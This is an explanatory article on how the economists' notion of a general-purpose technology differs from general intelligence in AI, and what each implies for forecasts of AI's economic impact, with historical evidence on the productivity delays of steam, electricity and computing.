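# General-purpose technology in economics and general intelligence in AI

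## What are the two meanings of "general", and what forecast depends on them?

In economics, a general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes invention more worthwhile for its users. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence is the ability of one system to learn and solve problems across many kinds of tasks, including ones it was not prepared for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the researchers' term for a machine that would have this ability at roughly the human level. Writers now apply both ideas to AI and draw opposite forecasts from them about how soon AI will change the economy.

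In economics, "general" refers to how many uses people find for a technology. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) describes a general-purpose technology as one that has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy. In AI research, "general" refers to how many kinds of problem one system can solve. Electricity is general only in the economic sense, because it runs lamps, lifts and refrigerators but doesn't solve problems. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* (2026), an essay on the confusion between the two senses, remarks, "Nobody asked whether electricity was intelligent." Conversely, a generally intelligent machine would have almost no economic uses if it never left its laboratory or cost too much to run.

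The abbreviation "GPT" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Economists use it for general-purpose technology, a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in 1995. In AI it stands for generative pre-trained transformer, a type of language model. OpenAI released the first public version in 2018, according to EBSCO's *Generative pre-trained transformers (GPT)*. The title of Eloundou, Manning and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) is a pun meaning that these language models are general-purpose technologies. The rest of the paper uses the full term "general-purpose technologies". Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, still warns readers not to confuse the two meanings.

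### Invention, adoption and diffusion

A forecast of when a technology will "arrive" can refer to several dates. Invention is the creation of a new method. Adoption is the first use of the technology by a person or firm, however light. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through an economy, including the changes in work and organisation that make it productive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) add a stage between invention and adoption called innovation, which is the development of products that people can use.

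Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates their scheme with lawyers. Training the next large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) is invention. Building a legal research tool on that model is innovation, and persuading many law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Adoption happens at each firm when its first lawyer tries the tool, but the firm may need years after that to change how it trains juniors, checks their work and bills for it.

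Writers use "adoption" in different ways. Everett Rogers, who wrote the classic 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, defined it more strictly, as "full use" of an innovation, according to EBSCO's overview of his theory. Two writers can therefore date the adoption of the same technology years apart while agreeing on the facts.

These dates can lie decades apart because different people do the work at each stage, and most of them start only after the previous stage has produced something. Electricity is the standard example. *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper on AI and military change, dates the first dynamo (electrical generator) for industrial use to the 1870s and the full effect of electricity on manufacturing productivity to the 1920s. Narayanan and Kapoor, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, count nearly 40 years from Thomas Edison's first central generating station. *Artificial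 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives two to four decades between first adoption and productivity gains across manufacturing. Much of the difference between these figures comes from their starting points, which are a machine, a power station and a factory's first use of electricity.

Industries also adopt new technology at different speeds. Makers of computers and hearing aids were using semiconductors within a decade of the transistor's introduction, according to *Engines of Power*. The telephone industry took much longer, even though its needs had largely inspired the research behind the transistor.

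Software removes one of the old delays, since a company can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Their example is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users were using them on any given day. The figure is from 2025 and covers only one feature, but it shows how few people can be using a widely available tool.

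Forecasters can seem to disagree when they are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects how long respondents expected deployment to take, and some reflects the wording of the questions.

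### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new case. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred among those cases.

Suppose a builder promises a family that a house extension will take four months. The family looks up the last 50 extensions in the town and finds that 40 took more than six months. Those 50 extensions are the reference class, and the base rate for taking more than six months is 80 percent. The builder objects that this extension will use prefabricated parts. If five of the 50 used them, and one of those five took more than six months, the narrower class gives a base rate of 20 percent, though from very few cases.

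Suppose that none of the 50 used prefabricated parts. The narrower class is then empty and gives no rate. The family can use the 80 percent rate, reasoning that permits and bad weather caused most of the delays and would delay a prefabricated extension just as long. Or it can set aside the town's record and estimate the time from what it knows about the building method.

A base rate can also be a typical length of time. The gradual-diffusion base rate is the forecast, based on earlier general-purpose technologies, that large economic effects arrive decades after a technology is invented.

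### The two arguments

The gradual argument applies that base rate to AI:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change the economy.
3. So AI's large economic effects will take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to stating the argument in this form. They write that applications of electricity, computers and the internet took several decades to develop and spread, and that "we should expect the same to happen with AI as well." The economist Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, also infers from the label that productivity gains will be slow and uneven, with the dynamo as his example. Eloundou and colleagues write that the consequences of general-purpose technologies unfold over decades, but they decline to predict a timeline for language models.

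Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual, even if AI capabilities continue to advance rapidly.

The rival argument denies that the comparison holds:

1. AI is becoming generally intelligent.
2. No earlier technology was generally intelligent.
3. So the record of earlier technologies does not apply to AI.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, gives the intuition behind it. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains. If machines also replace brain power, it is unclear what work people would move to. The post concludes that even the Industrial Revolution is too weak a comparison.

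The premises of the two arguments are compatible. AI could be a general-purpose technology and also be on its way to general intelligence, so a person can accept all four premises and still have to choose between the conclusions. The conclusions are not exact opposites, because "the record does not apply" leaves the timing open, as it did for the family, who had no past prefabricated extensions to compare with. Anyone who wants to conclude that AI's effects will be fast needs a further premise about how generally intelligent machines would affect the usual delays.

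### Where the meaning of "general" can change

An argument fails if a key word changes meaning from one premise to the next. Logicians call this equivocation, and it is an easy mistake to make with "general" in both arguments.

The second premise of the gradual argument rests on steam and electricity, which were general in the economist's sense that many industries found uses for them. AI has to be general in the same sense for the first premise to support the argument. A writer might instead support that premise by observing that one language model can translate, write code and tutor students, but this describes what a single system can do, and no steam engine could do anything comparable. If "general" means the ability of one system to solve many kinds of problem, the gradual argument has no earlier cases to draw on. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) brings the two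 senses together when it asks, "How well does the General Intelligence paradigm of AI meet these criteria?", because the criteria are the economists'. Answering that question requires evidence of what happens in industries that use AI.

Someone making the rival argument might confuse the two meanings in the opposite direction, by citing the use of chatbots for nearly everything as evidence that AI is becoming generally intelligent. People came to use electricity for nearly everything too, so if wide use is enough to make a technology general, the premise that no earlier technology was general is false. That premise is easy to grant if "general" has the AI researcher's meaning, but then wide use is no longer evidence that AI is becoming general.

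Some uses of "general" fall between the two senses, which makes it harder to notice a shift from one to the other. The European Union's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* treats this as the economist's definition. That is doubtful, because the Act's definition is based on the range of tasks one model can perform, whereas an economist would count the industries that use it.

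Narayanan and Kapoor use "general" in yet another sense when they describe progress in computing as a "ladder of generality". Each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. With machine learning, for instance, programmers collect examples instead of writing out rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, we can't infer from this trend that AGI will eventually do everything "out of the box", without anyone needing to build applications. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers could collect experience on real roads.

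The meaning of "AI" can also shift within an argument. A writer may show that today's language models are a general-purpose technology and then draw a conclusion about much more capable systems that do not exist yet. The rival argument carries the same risk, because a machine that is becoming generally intelligent may be in use for years before it gets there, and the historical record might apply to those years.

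### What evidence the steps need

To show that AI is a general-purpose technology, one needs evidence of how many industries use it, whether it keeps improving for them, and whether they are inventing things of their own because of it. Scores on AI tests cannot establish this. To show that AI is becoming generally intelligent, one needs to test single systems on many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones, and to have an agreed definition of success. Agreement is a long way off. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in current use, ranging from doing most economically valuable work to automating AI research itself.

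Showing that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades requires dated cases that all use the same starting and finishing events and were not chosen for their slowness. Showing that no earlier technology was generally intelligent requires very little research, but supporters of this premise also have to show that the difference matters for speed, because every new technology differs from earlier ones in some way.

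Both conclusions therefore depend on what caused the earlier delays. The gradual argument holds only if AI's users will face the same causes. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest several that they might, including safety rules, the social harm from experimenting on people, and the large amount of unwritten knowledge inside organisations. The rival argument requires evidence that general intelligence would weaken or remove such causes. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect rapid diffusion think that highly capable systems could adapt themselves to each organisation, learn on the job, and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. Their opponents answer that regulators, liability law and the building of physical infrastructure would slow adoption however capable the systems were.

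Sarma and colleagues doubt that ordinary adoption and productivity figures can show which view is right, since both are consistent with fast adoption and little measured productivity gain. They suggest that answering the question may require observing systems far more capable than those of early 2026 as they meet these barriers, or developing a theory of how capable a system must be to overcome them.

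## What makes a technology general-purpose in economics?

Economists used to represent technology in their growth models as a single number that raised output. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, objected that such models cannot distinguish the arrival of the microprocessor from that of "yet another electronic gadget". Most later writers start from the definition in this working paper, which the two published in a journal in 1995.

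They picture the technologies of an era as a tree, with a handful of basic technologies at the top and the many industries that use them below. Each technology at the top performs a generic function, a basic operation that a large share of products and production methods need.

Economists' three criteria for a general-purpose technology (wide use, continuing improvement and a spur to users' inventions) come from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's paper. The first two are linked, because more industries find the technology worth using as its generic function gets cheaper or better. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the third "innovational complementarity". It works in both directions, because users' inventions also make further advances in the technology more profitable.

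The requirement of innovational complementarity excludes many useful products. Cheaper nails save a builder money but give her little reason to design houses differently. Cheap electric motors meet the requirement because they let manufacturers place each machine where it was needed, which gave them a reason to redesign their factories.

### Rotary motion and binary logic

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's older example is continuous rotary motion, which the steam engine and later the electric motor supplied. It was not obvious that so many trades could use it. Sewing, polishing and cutting were done by hand, and mechanising them often made no economic sense until engines became much cheaper relative to their power. People in one industry after another then put great ingenuity into finding uses for rotary motion.

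Their modern example is binary logic, the generic function of electronic circuits. Almost any device turns an input into a result through a series of steps, and a circuit of on-off elements can reproduce most of those steps. In a mechanical clock, for example, a train of gears slows a fast movement down to the speed of the hands. An electronic clock does this with a chain of identical components called flip-flops, each of which halves the speed. A quartz crystal in a watch vibrates 32,768 times a second, and 15 flip-flops in a row bring that down to once a second.

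Replacing a few gears in a clock with flip-flops takes many more components. But gears come in many sizes and tooth counts, while the flip-flops in a clock can be the same as those in a computer, so manufacturers could make them in huge volumes and learn to make them cheaply. The price of a kilobit of computer memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than a cent about 20 years later. Eventually microprocessors were used even in car engines, whose makers had never thought of mixing fuel and air as computing.

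A technology's generic function is not always clear. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017) point out that early steam engines produced a back-and-forth motion, which craftsmen had known for centuries how to turn into rotation. One could equally say that the engine's real contribution was power that did not depend on location, since a mill no longer had to stand by a river. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey leave the generic function out of their definition, partly to avoid such arguments and partly because many narrower technologies have one too.

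### Why everyone may wait

Innovational complementarity can leave a worthwhile technology undeveloped. Suppose that three industries are each considering whether to redesign their factories. The redesign costs an industry 10. It returns 8 with today's electric motor, a loss of 2, but would return 16 with a better one. A motor maker could develop the better motor for 12 and would earn 5 from each industry that redesigns, which the industry pays out of its 16. (The cost of manufacturing the motors is left aside for now.)

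If everyone goes ahead, each industry gains 16 − 10 − 5 = 1 and the maker gains 15 − 12 = 3. The gains are different if only some of them act:

| Who acts | Gain to each industry that redesigns | Gain to the motor maker |
|---|---|---|
| One industry, using today's motor | −2 | 0 |
| The maker alone | none redesigns | −12 |
| The maker and one industry | 1 | −7 |
| The maker and two industries | 1 | −2 |
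| The maker and all three industries | 1 | 3 |

With the old motor and the old factories in place, none of the four parties can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The situation in which all four have changed is also a Nash equilibrium, and it is better for all of them.

Confidence might be enough to get from one to the other. If the maker were sure that all three industries would redesign once the better motor was on sale, it would develop the motor. But the maker needs all three to cover its costs, and an industry that has just paid for new steam engines may hold back.

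### Too little, too late

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that an economy will innovate too little even assuming it reaches the best equilibrium available. This is a stronger claim than that an economy can get stuck.

In their model, z is the quality of the general-purpose technology, w is its price, and T is the technological level that a user reaches through its own research. Each user chooses T to maximise

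π(w, z, T) − C(T),

where π is the user's return before research costs and C(T) is the cost of the research needed to reach T. The return rises with quality and falls with price. Innovational complementarity is the assumption that a higher T adds more to the return when z is higher (in calculus, ∂²π/∂z∂T > 0). It follows that users do more research when the technology improves.

The maker chooses z, and usually w as well, to maximise

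(w − c)X − G(z),

where c is the cost of manufacturing one unit, X is the number of units that all users buy, and G(z) is the cost of the maker's research. Users with a higher T buy more units, so the maker does more research when its users do. Each side's research therefore encourages the other's.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg compare the market outcome with the choices of a planner who wants the largest total gain. The planner would set the price equal to the manufacturing cost and count every user's benefit when choosing the quality. They prove that both z and T would be higher than in the market, and that at least as many industries would use the technology. For the proof, they assume that a quality improvement is worth at least as much to the users as it adds to the maker's profit. They consider this plausible and add that the result may hold without it.

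The shortfall comes from two externalities, which are effects on other people that a decision-maker has no reason to take into account. One is between the maker and each user. Suppose everyone in the motor example has acted, and the maker could improve the motor again for 9. The improvement would be worth 4 to each industry, or 12 in all, but the maker could raise its price by only 2 per industry, collecting 6 in total. The maker would lose 3, so it does not make the improvement, even though the total benefit would exceed the cost by 3.

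Users also invest too little. Suppose an industry could spend 3 on a further redesign that returns 5 and requires extra motors, which cost 1 to make and sell for 3. The redesign would yield an overall gain of 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, but the industry would lose 1 because it pays the maker's markup of 2, which works like a tax on the redesign.

No single price solves both problems. Selling motors at manufacturing cost would give users the right incentive to redesign, but the maker would earn nothing to pay for research. If the maker could charge each user the full value of the motor, it would have the right incentive to improve it, but users would gain nothing from their own inventions. Any price between these extremes leaves at least one side innovating too little, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg do not blame monopoly pricing.

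The other externality is among the users. Suppose that the third industry's redesign costs 11.5 instead of 10. It would now lose 0.5 by going ahead, so it stays out. With only two customers, the maker doesn't develop the motor, and the other two industries lose their gains as well. If the third industry had gone ahead, the four parties together would have gained 4.5. The others would be willing to pay it to join, but in an ordinary market the industries just buy motors and don't deal with one another.

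A large, demanding customer can sometimes spur the development of a general-purpose technology. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department paid high prices for electronic components that manufacturers could not yet make, and it took on part of their risk by committing to buy. Other buyers then benefited from the better components. Companies can also play this role, as the Bell telephone system and IBM did in electronics. The railways' need for steel rails had a similar effect on materials in the 19th century.

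Bresnahan and Trajtenberg explain why innovation also comes late with a model in which the maker and the users take turns, each developing its next generation in response to the other's last one. How far both sides advance depends on how well each can foresee what the other will do. In their example, computer makers in 1991 expected Intel's next microprocessor in late 1992, with about two million transistors. They could therefore start designing new computers before the chip existed, although some of the work had to wait until they could test it. If firms deal at arm's length, buying and selling without sharing plans, all of this work has to wait. Each step then takes longer, and technology on both sides settles at a lower level.

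Firms can reduce these problems by agreeing to develop their products together. But such agreements also benefit firms outside them, so each firm would rather let others arrange them. When IBM and AT&T dominated their markets, they could coordinate much of this development themselves. As competition grew, alliances and standards committees took over some of the coordination, though Bresnahan and Trajtenberg doubt that these groups capture most of the lost benefit.

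The link from this model to the growth of whole economies is less firm. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg analyse one technology and its users, and they acknowledge that they infer the effects on growth without modelling the rest of the economy. They propose a test but leave the estimation to future work. If they are right, research by the maker and research by the users should together raise productivity by more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra effect should be largest early in a technology's era and shrink as the technology matures.

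### A list that begins with farming

Other economists define the category more broadly. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar trace the West's growth to technological revolutions over the last 10,000 years and count 24 general-purpose technologies. Their list starts with the domestication of plants and animals and includes writing, bronze, the water wheel, printing, the steam engine, electricity, the computer and biotechnology. It also includes ways of organising work, such as the factory system and mass production.

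The list is long partly because of how they treat use. In 1998 the same three economists had proposed a definition that Nicholas Crafts (2004) adopts in his study of steam power. The definition requires scope for improvement, wide use, many uses, and complementarities with other technologies. Wide use and many uses usually go together, but a technology can have one without the other. The three-masted sailing ship was used mostly to carry people and goods across oceans, yet many trades depended on it.

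In their 2017 review, Bekar and colleagues offer two definitions, one requiring many uses and the other only wide use, and they prefer the second. They identify a general-purpose technology by six characteristics:

- A cluster of supporting technologies develops along with it.
- It makes many later inventions possible or affordable.
- Some of the technologies it is linked to transform society, politics or the economy.
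- It has no close substitutes.
- It has a wide range of applications.
- It starts out crude and becomes more complex.

The sailing ship meets these tests through effects that a narrower definition could miss. Ocean trade required large, risky investments, so merchants developed joint-stock companies and marine insurance. Navigators crossing the Atlantic found that their compasses no longer pointed in the expected direction. This problem stimulated the study of magnetism, which later contributed to electric power generation.

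Bekar and colleagues have a theoretical reason for wanting a long list of general-purpose technologies. If each era has only one, economists can't study how several compete or combine, as computing and biotechnology do now. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also allowed for a handful at a time.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, thought the boundary was unclear. Almost every mechanical device needs screws, but the book's list of general-purpose technologies leaves them out and includes ships. He also distinguished electricity, which is used to produce many other goods, from a printing press, which produces one kind of output that people use in many ways. He wrote that "the reader must decide" how many links to other techniques are enough.

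Bekar and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that screws have close substitutes, so they fail one of the six tests. This works for screws, since a carpenter can often use nails or glue, but the test is harder to apply evenly to the technologies on the list. Bekar and colleagues write that steam competed with water wheels and electricity competed with steam, and during those contests a mill owner had a choice of power source. Whether a technology has close substitutes depends on how many of its uses one considers and on the date, because a technology that is replaceable when it is new may become indispensable later.

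### Disputes over the category

The economic historian Alexander Field doubted that the category had any firm basis. He compared eleven published lists of general-purpose technologies. *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) reports that only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on all of them. Field also argued that breadth of use is a poor guide to importance, since the cotton gin had large economic effects with only one purpose and the felt-tipped pen made little difference despite having many.

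Bekar and colleagues accept that some important inventions are not general-purpose and that borderline cases will always exist. They compare the category to "monopoly" and "oligopoly", which economists find useful even though no exact number of competitors separates one market type from the next. This is a fair defence of a category with blurred edges, but it doesn't explain why specialists agree on so few members. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants an average from past cases, because an average over three technologies since 1700 could be very different from one over 24 since the beginning of farming.

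In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to test whether electricity, the best-known example of a general-purpose technology, fits the definition. Inventors cite the earlier patents they build on, so the citations a patent receives give some indication of its influence. Researchers measure a patent's generality by how widely the patents citing it are spread across fields. On the usual scale, a patent scores 0 if all its citations come from one field and 0.8 if they come equally from five. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTS with Patent Data*, built measures of this kind from three million US patents.

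Moser and Nicholas looked at the citations that patents from the 1920s received between 1976 and 2002. Electricity patents had lower generality scores than patents in other fields, received fewer citations, and stopped being cited sooner. They concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

Bekar and colleagues answer that patent citations record legal connections, which can differ from technical ones. The inventor of a washing machine does not need to cite a patent on electric power, although the machine is useless without electricity. The study classed some parts of the electrical system, such as a silver-copper alloy for electrical contacts, as chemical inventions. It also left out computers and communications for lack of data. Many of the gains from electricity came from new factory layouts that nobody patented. These are strong reasons to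 think citations understate electricity's reach.

They also argue more generally that failing to find evidence that a technology is general-purpose can never prove that it isn't, because the evidence may turn up later. This is less persuasive, because the same argument could be used to defend any candidate against any negative result, and they concede that a claim becomes "dubious" if researchers can't find evidence for all six characteristics.

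Other studies support classifying electricity as a general-purpose technology. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017) also uses patents, from 1860 to 1930, and finds that electricity meets the criteria. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) instead uses Swedish industrial data and finds that electrification clearly raised energy productivity (output per unit of energy) in broad branches of industry that used electricity for several purposes. Patents can support either conclusion, depending largely on which ones a researcher counts and over what period.

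Even if electricity is a general-purpose technology, that may not tell us much about growth. Ristuccia and Solomou collected figures on electricity use per worker in manufacturing in five countries before the Second World War. In the United States, output per worker grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s, compared with 1.9 percent between 1900 and 1913. The other four countries electrified later and along similar paths, but their productivity grew differently. Growth sped up gradually throughout the interwar period in Britain and Japan. In France it sped up in the 1920s and stalled in the 1930s, and in Germany there was no statistically clear acceleration.

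They also compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Electricity use rose faster than output in 79 of them, so electrification was clearly under way. Yet the correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The British figures are weak evidence by themselves, because five years is a short time for gains that depend on rebuilding factories to appear, and the period included a deep slump. The comparison between countries is stronger evidence because it covers decades. It suggests that economic policy and other national conditions can outweigh or hide the effect of a general-purpose technology.

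Bekar and colleagues reply that their theory never required a productivity surge. Some early models did predict a slowdown followed by a surge, but their builders designed them to produce that pattern. In a later model by Carlaw and Lipsey, several general-purpose technologies exist at once, at different stages of development, and their effects on the economy often cancel out. Growth in this model eventually stops without new ones, because the opportunities for invention gradually run out, so a technology can sustain growth without speeding it up.

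This answers the evidence from the five countries, but it also makes the theory less informative. Ristuccia and Solomou had already objected that a theory whose technologies might or might not speed up growth amounts to little more than the truism that big changes have big effects. It is plausible that growth would otherwise have been lower, but this is hard to check because nobody can observe the same economy without electricity. The category seems more useful for explaining how invention in one industry depends on invention in another than for predicting when or how much an economy will grow.

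### Speed and competence

Ristuccia and Solomou object that the theory concentrates on how widely a technology spreads and neglects how quickly it spreads and how much each user gains. The definitions don't specify a speed, so a technology could meet all of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria in five years or in a hundred. In their model of alternating moves, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg explicitly set aside the technology's spread from one industry to another, and all users respond at the same time.

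Slow diffusion is a separate assumption in the theory. Bekar and colleagues compare Carlaw and Lipsey's model of general-purpose technologies with other models, and list slow diffusion among the features that none of the others contain. They also consider lasers, which are used in astronomy, shops and hospitals. In their view, lasers meet all six tests but fitted into existing ways of working and did not require major changes to the structure of the economy. Calling a technology general-purpose therefore does not imply that its users will have to reorganise as factory owners did.

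The definitions also don't cover what the technology can do without its users' ingenuity. A motor turns a shaft and a flip-flop halves a frequency, and people in other industries work out what to do with them. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the users do this work themselves and pay C(T) for it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mention in a footnote that a better general-purpose technology might also reduce this cost, but they ignore the possibility because it would not alter their analysis. It could, however, make a large difference to how long the work takes. An electric motor can't help plan a new factory layout. A computer helps somewhat with the drawings and calculations, and a machine that could plan the layout itself would help far more.

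## Why did steam, electricity and computing take decades to raise productivity?

Steam, electricity and information technology, the three technologies that economists agree are general-purpose, each took decades to produce a large gain in measured productivity. The length of the delay depends on which invention is taken as the start and which gain as the end, and its causes differed from case to case.

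### Measuring one technology's contribution

Most of the evidence comes from growth accounting. An economist takes the growth in output and subtracts the part that extra capital and extra labour would explain. What remains is growth in total factor productivity:

ΔA/A = ΔY/Y − s<sub>K</sub>(ΔK/K) − s<sub>L</sub>(ΔL/L)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and each s is an input's share of national income. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, and that capital earns 30 percent of national income and labour earns 70 percent. Total factor productivity then grows by 3 − 1.2 − 0.7 = 1.1 percent.

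Economists estimate how much a technology adds to productivity growth by summing two effects. The first is that workers have more of the new equipment, and the second is that the technology gets cheaper to supply. In Britain between 1850 and 1870, income from steam engines was about 1.2 percent of national income and steam power per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year, so the first effect added 0.012 × 5.2 = 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Users may also gain by reorganising their work around the technology, but economists often leave out these gains, which they call spillovers, because they are hard to measure.

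The result is the technology's contribution to growth, which may be larger than the growth the economy would have lost without it. If there had been no steam engines, some mill owners would have built more water wheels.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and the first commercial ones began operating in 1776. Mine owners were already using the older Newcomen engine. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800, compared with 120,000 of water power. Steam did not match water power until 1830. By 1870 it supplied about 90 percent of Britain's combined steam, water and wind power. Even then, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

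Crafts estimates how much steam added to the yearly growth of output per worker, in percentage points:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to productivity before 1830, although most people think of that period as the age of steam. Its largest contribution came 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

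Early steam engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. One horsepower cost a Manchester textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, had built high-pressure engines early in the century, but these weren't profitable in textile mills until a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. The yearly cost then fell to about £13 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

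The length of the delay depends partly on what counts as the invention. Railways made up about two-thirds of steam's contribution to productivity growth in 1850–70, and Britain's first major line opened only in 1830. If the railway is treated as a separate invention, its delay was 20 to 40 years. Stationary engines contributed most after 1870, more than a century after Watt.

Crafts thinks spillovers from steam were negligible before 1850, so they would not have made it important earlier than these figures suggest. Inventors had developed the major textile machines for other sources of power, and Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) makes the deliberately generous assumption that steam was responsible for all the growth in total factor productivity in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and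 1860, which adds only 0.22 percentage points a year. Spillovers were probably larger after 1850, when smoother-running engines and steamships helped manufacturers to concentrate and specialise, so counting them would increase steam's main effect without making it earlier.

### Electricity

The industrial dynamo dates from the 1870s, and Edison began selling electricity from a central station in 1882. A factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Their share had passed half by 1919 and reached about 78 percent in 1929.

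Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft that hung from the factory ceiling. Belts and pulleys carried the motion from this "line shaft" to the machines. The shaft turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, even if the work would have flowed better in another layout.

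At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Factories then moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines, and finally to "unit drive", with a motor on every machine.

Unit drive let owners arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories because the buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

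The gains appeared after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which points to a common cause. Devine's figures show that output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in ten years. The rise is what one would expect if factories were getting more work out of their buildings and machines.

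David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated more in industries that used unit drive more. Crafts uses this result to calculate that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth in manufacturing during the 1920s, about half of the acceleration. Manufacturing was roughly 30 percent of the economy, so this spillover added about 0.7 points a year to productivity growth in the whole economy. Without it, electricity would have contributed only about 0.3 points, so most of the measured gain came from how factory owners used the motors.

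Even the 2.4 points may not be due to electricity alone. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think that these changes and electrification reinforced each other, so their effects are hard to separate. This interaction may also help explain why Ristuccia and Solomou found no similar surge in some other countries that electrified.

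### Computing

Businesses began using electronic computers in the early 1950s. Intel introduced the microprocessor, the key component of the personal computer, in 1971, and about half of American homes had a computer by 2000. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as Solow's paradox.

In the slowdown behind his remark, growth in US output per hour fell from 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2 percent between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, lists three explanations that economists offered. Official statistics might be missing the gains, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the gains might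 require a long and costly transition. David favoured the last. He had compared the computer to the dynamo in a 1990 study, and thought that both required new equipment, skills, laws and ways of organising firms. He also warned that productivity gains were not guaranteed.

Crafts doubts that there was a paradox. Using estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, he puts information technology's contribution to US productivity growth at about 0.7 percentage points a year in 1974–90, nearly twice the most that steam ever contributed. He is puzzled instead that economists had expected so much so soon. The comparison favours computing somewhat, because US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality improvements and nobody has done the same for steam engines. But Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds only about 0.2 points.

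A technology can contribute to growth while overall growth slows for other reasons. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau's 2003 paper *General Purpose Technologies* points out that productivity growth began to decline more than a decade before the microprocessor. That makes it hard to blame the slowdown entirely on the difficulty of adapting to computers. The paper cites one study that attributes much of the slowdown to information technology and another that argues the opposite.

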